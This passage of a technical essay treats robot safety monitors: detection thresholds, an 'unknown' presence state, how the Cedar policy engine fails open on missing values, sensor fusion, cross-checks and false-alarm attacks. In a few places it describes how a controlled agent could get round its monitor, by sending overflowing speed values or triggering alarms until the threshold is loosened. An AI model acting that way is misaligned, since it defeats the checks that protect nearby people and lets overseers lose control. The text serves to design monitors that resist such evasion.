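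To set a limit on the chance that a person is present, suppose that moving fast beside a person is $R$ times as bad as slowing down when nobody is there. The robot should then slow down whenever the chance exceeds $1/(1+R)$. With $R$ = 1,000 the limit is about 0.1%, so the robot can move at full speed after a negative reading from the detector with a 1% miss rate, but not after one from the detector with a 30% miss rate. With $R$ = 10,000 it should slow down in both cases. Choosing $R$ is a judgement about harm, and 1,000 is surely too low for a machine that could kill someone. Safety standards don't let a developer trade injuries against lost time like this, but the calculation is a useful check on a detection threshold.

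Suppose a lower threshold cuts the night-time miss rate from 30% to 10% but raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 10%. The chance that a person is present after a negative reading falls to 0.6%, which is still about six times the limit, and the robot slows down when nobody is there in nearly a tenth of its movements. Lowering the threshold helps, but it can't make up for information missing from the dark image.

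### Present, absent and unknown

If a presence signal has only two values, the dark room must be classed as "present" or "absent". A third value, "unknown", lets the monitor treat it separately. Industry has done this for years. FreeMove, a Veo Robotics system that monitors robot cells with several 3D sensors, classifies space as empty, occupied or unknown, according to The Robot Report. Space counts as empty only if the sensors can see something behind it. If no signal comes back, perhaps because dark jeans absorbed it, the space is unknown and the robot treats it as occupied. The same applies to space hidden by the arm or a workpiece, which Veo's Vu says in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* "could, at some point in time, contain a human body part".

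"Absent" then requires its own evidence, much as a lidar certificate that a space is empty requires points from behind that space. For an ordinary camera, the best available evidence is a negative reading taken under conditions where the developer has measured the miss rate. The table lists some reasons to withhold "absent" and ways to detect them.

| Cause | How the system can notice | Example |
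|---|---|---|
| Low light | A light meter that covers the same area as the camera | The light is below the lowest level in the developer's tests |
| Blocked view | Marks on the floor or wall vanish from the picture | A pallet hides half the aisle |
| Stale data | The monitor compares the capture time with its own clock | The newest picture is more than 0.2 s old |
| Failed self-test | A small lamp in view blinks in a pattern that the monitor knows | The picture has frozen, although its timestamps look fresh |
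| Disagreement | The monitor compares sensors that cover the same area | Radar follows something that the camera doesn't show |

The detector's own score is a poor substitute for these checks because darkness lowers the scores of real people. If the system reports "present" above one score, "absent" below another and "unknown" in between, someone wearing a black coat in the dark can be reported as "absent". The checks on viewing conditions should therefore not depend on the detector. They should also apply to each part of the floor separately, so that one dark corner doesn't slow the robot everywhere.

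Before the system returns to "absent" after a period of darkness, it has to check every place a person could have reached in that time, including places it had cleared earlier. In ten seconds, a person can walk 16 m and then stand behind a shelf.

The third value doesn't cover misses that give no warning. The cars that failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips failed in the dark and also under street lighting, where a light meter would have shown no problem.

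Standards are moving in this direction. A draft replacement for the 2019 specification for safety sensors, published in Slovenia as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), again provides for confidence information and limits how often surroundings may cause a loss of detection. National committees had until May 1, 2026 to vote on it, and the text can still change.

### A missing value in Cedar

When a sensor feed drops out, a program may send no presence value at all. The Safe Hands rule reads that value from Cedar's *context*, a record of facts that accompanies each request. If the record lacks `human_in_workspace`, Cedar can't evaluate the prohibition. According to Cedar's documentation, each rule comes out as true, false or error, and the engine then decides in this order:

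1. If any prohibition is true, it refuses the request.
2. Otherwise, if any permission is true, it allows the request.
3. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. When the prohibition on moving fast near a person produces one, the operator's permission still applies, and the arm may move at full speed. Cedar's diagnostics list the faulty rule, but the decision is still "allow", so the system fails open.

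One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) gives an example of the same fault in an office network. A prohibition blocks an administrators' connection unless the value `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For outside callers, the surrounding program omits the value instead of setting it to false, so Cedar skips the prohibition and lets them in.

Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when any rule produces an error, but rejected this because adding one faulty rule could then shut down an application with 100 working ones. That worry is sensible for a photo-sharing service, but near a robot arm, a sudden refusal is usually a smaller problem than ignoring a safety rule that failed.

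The program around Cedar could prevent Safe Hands from failing this way by always supplying a value, or by refusing whenever the diagnostics list an error. A missing safe speed for the arm could cause the same fault less obviously. Cedar doesn't evaluate the second half of an "and" condition when the first half is false. If the arm's description lacks the safe speed, the rule runs without error while the room is empty and first fails when somebody walks in, so only a test with a person present would reveal the fault.

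Adding the third value without rewriting the rule would make things worse. The old condition expects true or false, so the text "unknown" causes a type error and Cedar skips the prohibition. A safer version names the one value that lifts the limit:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"move", resource)
when { context.speed > resource.safe_speed_near_human }
unless { context has presence && context.presence == "absent" };
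```

The `has` operator checks that the value exists before Cedar reads it. The table shows what happens to a fast command from an authorized operator under each rule.

| Presence input | Original prohibition | Rewritten prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | Refused | Refused |
| Person absent | Allowed | Allowed |
| "unknown" | Allowed, with an error | Refused |
| Missing | Allowed, with an error | Refused |

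Cedar would still skip the rewritten rule if the commanded speed or the arm's safe speed were missing. Putting the condition into the permission as well closes that gap:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"move", resource)
when {
  context.speed <= resource.safe_speed_near_human ||
  (context has presence && context.presence == "absent")
};
```

An error here makes Cedar skip the permission, and without a permission it denies the request. The prohibition is still useful because it would override any broader permission that somebody might add later. A real rule would also check who the operator is.

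A *schema*, a description of the data that rules can expect, helps to find such mistakes before the robot runs:

```
action move appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Arm],
  context: { speed: Long, presence?: String }
};
```

The question mark makes the presence value optional. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that rejects any rule that reads an optional value without first checking that it exists. Marking the value as required is less safe, because the validator then assumes that every request will contain it and accepts a rule that lacks this check. By default, Cedar leaves it to the application to ensure that every request contains the value. Developers can turn on a check of each request, but it doesn't confirm that the arm's own record exists.

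The validator also doesn't rule out arithmetic overflow. Cedar reports an error when a sum is too large for 64 bits. If a rule added a margin to the commanded speed, an agent could remove the prohibition by sending a number large enough to cause an overflow. The Safe Hands rule only compares numbers, so it can't overflow.

Developers can also override Cedar's default in the program around it. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents a toolkit that refuses an agent's tool call whenever Cedar fails to evaluate a rule. The toolkit separately handles failures in the function that gathers the context, and one of its settings, "proceed", lets the call go ahead despite such a failure. On a robot, that function would fetch the presence signal, so "proceed" would bring back the original fault.

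Other policy languages have a separate result for uncertainty. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard, includes "Indeterminate" as a possible decision alongside permit and deny. XACML, the language ACAL grew out of, may also return "Indeterminate" when an input that the rule marks as required is missing, according to OASIS's *New Issue#83*. The program that controls the motors must still treat "Indeterminate" as a reason to slow down.

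### Combining sensors

Suppose a camera misses 30% of people in the dark, a thermal imager misses 5%, and each raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the monitor's overall miss and false alarm rates depend heavily on how it combines the two sensors.

| The robot slows when | Missed people | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects someone | 30% | 1% |
| The thermal imager detects someone | 5% | 1% |
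| Either detects someone | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Both detect someone | 33.5% | 0.01% |

Slowing when either sensor detects someone multiplies the miss rates and roughly adds the false alarm rates. With the earlier 5% starting chance, two negative readings leave a 0.08% chance that someone is there, just under the 0.1% limit that neither sensor meets alone. Slowing only when both sensors detect someone is worse than using the camera alone. If we add a radar that misses 10% of people and also has a 1% false alarm rate, a two-out-of-three vote misses 4.7% of people, about three times as many as the camera and imager miss under the "either" rule. Voting makes sense when misses and false alarms are about equally bad.

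The 1.5% figure assumes that the two sensors' misses are independent, which is rarely a safe assumption. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 20 stand behind a pallet where neither sensor can see them. The camera misses 280 of the other 980 and the imager misses 30, so the overall miss rates are still 30% and 5%. If these remaining misses are independent, both sensors miss about 9 more people. The pair then misses 2.9% of people, nearly double the 1.5% estimate, and the chance that someone is present after two negative readings rises to 0.15%. In the worst case, the camera misses everyone the imager misses, and the pair is no better than the imager alone.

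Some pairs of sensors share a weakness even though they work differently. Black clothing is hard for a camera to detect in the dark and can also leave holes in a lidar image. Pairing the camera with a thermal imager avoids that overlap, although a thick coat can hide a warm body. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that redundant parts may also depend on the same software, calibration, communication or power supply. A developer can measure the overlap by testing both sensors on the same people approaching in the dark and counting those that both miss. Multiplying the sensors' separately measured miss rates doesn't replace this test, because it assumes that they fail independently.

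IEC (2023) covers algorithms that combine measurements from several safety sensors, and the new draft standard has clauses on the detection capability and response time of combined sensors. Response time matters because a monitor that waits for the slower sensor can't respond any faster than that sensor does.

### Checking sensors against each other

Sensors that overlap can also expose each other's faults. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) treats a robot's perception programs as a network in which each can check others, and computes an upper bound on how many faulty programs the checks can detect. Simple cases show why there is a limit. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but that alone doesn't show which. With three sensors, a majority vote can identify one faulty sensor, but the vote is unreliable if two fail in the same way.

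A monitor can act before identifying which sensor is wrong. If one sensor detects a person and another doesn't, the robot should slow as though the person were there. If the disagreement lasts, the monitor should report a possible fault and keep the area marked "unknown" even after the detection disappears. The second sensor can overrule the detection only if it has a clear view of the floor or wall behind the spot where the person was detected.

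*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar comparison to cars. Each car computes the area an obstacle covers or hides from its lidar, and compares that area with its neighbours' scans. If the obstacle is false, a neighbour with a clear view of the same spot detects empty road. An attack that hides a real obstacle adds points to the victim's scan that are missing from the neighbours' scans. In simulation, the method correctly identified each type of attack and kept the car away from the real obstacle.

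The method assumes at most one attack at a time, and that false laser signals reach only one car's lidar. That seems reasonable for today's equipment, since each device covers a narrow angle, but it might not always hold. Warehouse robots could compare scans in the same way, or use fixed cameras. NVIDIA's forklift concept, which TÜV Rheinland has inspected, uses cameras outside the vehicle to watch the trailer and loading dock and to raise an alert when something blocks their view. Robots would need to sign their messages to each other, or an intruder could pose as a nearby robot and falsely confirm that an aisle is empty.

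When any sensor can slow the robot, an attacker who wants to hide a person has to deceive every sensor that covers the spot at once. Covering a lens and aiming a laser is not enough if a thermal imager also covers the spot. This protection depends on keeping each sensor's detections separate. In the simulation by Cao and colleagues, detectors that merged camera and lidar data lost most of the pedestrians after an attack on the lidar alone.

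### Slow down, add light, ask or stop

When the signal is "unknown" because something blocks the view, the robot can usually keep moving at reduced speed. The monitor acts as if a person were about to step out from the nearest edge of the hidden area and applies the ordinary speed limit for that distance. With the settings in the earlier speed table, a robot 2 m from a blind corner may travel at 1.41 m/s, and at 1 m it must slow to 0.56 m/s.

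A room that is dark throughout has no such edge, because an undetected person could be right beside the robot. Slowing then helps only if contact at the lower speed is harmless. Cutting the speed to a quarter cuts the kinetic energy to a sixteenth, which may be enough to make contact harmless for a light, padded arm with an empty gripper, but not for a loaded forklift or an arm holding a knife.

When the area is too dark for the camera, adding light can fix the problem. In the earlier example, a dark coat gave the camera 2 electrons per pixel at 1 lux. A lamp that raises the light to 50 lux would bring this to 100, and the next pictures would show whether anyone is there. This might delay the robot by less than a second. An infrared lamp could do the same without dazzling anyone, if the camera is sensitive to infrared. Light doesn't remove a pallet or a reflection, though, and one car in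 the IIHS tests slowed less for a dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10. The monitor should keep the area at "unknown" until it has measured the new light level and received a fresh reading.

Asking a person is slow but can supply information the robot's sensors lack. It works best with someone on site, since a remote operator who sees the same black image can only guess. Silence after a spoken "Is anyone there?" proves little, because a worker may be wearing ear protection. The answer also has to reach the monitor through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a button on the wall.

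Stopping isn't always safe, even though it is the obvious choice when the other responses fail. The survey of trustworthy robots says an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load, or in physical contact with someone. If a care robot stops halfway through lifting a patient, the patient is left suspended, and if an arm stops while pinning someone's hand, the hand stays pinned. Melonee Wise, quoted in Tech Briefs, counts safety responses and payload control among seven problems to solve before humanoids can leave their work cells.

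A monitor that can only refuse commands is badly suited to these cases. It may refuse the movement that would free a trapped hand, and it cannot stop a movement already under way when the light goes out. Developers need to choose the fallback for each task in advance, such as lowering the load or opening the gripper, and put it in a fixed program that runs without a request from the agent. The fallback needs its own limits, because lowering a load could injure someone underneath.

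### What needless stops cost

The time lost to caution depends heavily on how the robot resumes. If a robot makes 1,000 movements a shift, 950 of them with nobody nearby, a 10% false alarm rate makes it react needlessly 95 times. It loses about 8 minutes if each reaction is a five-second slow-down that ends by itself, but more than an hour and a half if each is a stop that takes somebody a minute to walk over and reset.

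The second arrangement is also dangerous, because it gives workers a reason to defeat the safety device. They can tape over a sensor, bridge its contacts or leave the machine in maintenance mode. A robot whose sensor has a 30% miss rate is then safer than one whose sensor has a 1% miss rate but has been bypassed. Shackleford and colleagues raised the productivity problem in 2012, but people seem to have measured surprisingly little since. Experiments that compare slowing, lighting, asking and stopping on the same robot, with real staff over several weeks, would be more useful than another detector benchmark.

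Until such results exist, a developer can at least log every needless reaction with its cause. If one camera reports "unknown" every afternoon, the cause is probably low sun through a window, which a blind would fix. Raising the detection threshold would hide the problem, but the system would then miss more people all day.

### Halting a robot with false warnings

Rules that treat doubt as danger are easy to exploit. If a robot slows when any sensor detects someone, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor, often with just a piece of tape over the lens. Sato and colleagues held a self-driving vehicle in place with a false wall for as long as they kept up the attack. A thief might stop a delivery robot this way to rob it, and a competitor might idle a warehouse.

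An attacker who can only trigger false alarms can still cause missed detections if the alarms continue for days and the staff lower the sensitivity or switch the rule off. For the same reason, software shouldn't raise the threshold automatically after many false alarms. Otherwise, an agent that can trigger alarms, for instance by waving its arm in front of a camera, could weaken the rule that restrains it.

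Graded responses limit what the attacker gains, because a robot that moves slowly past an unexplained detection still finishes its deliveries, though later. If another sensor has a clear view of the space behind a false wall, comparing the sensors can rule the wall out within about a second. If no other sensor does, the robot should stay slow and call for an inspection, and the inspector can check for tape on the lens before changing any settings.
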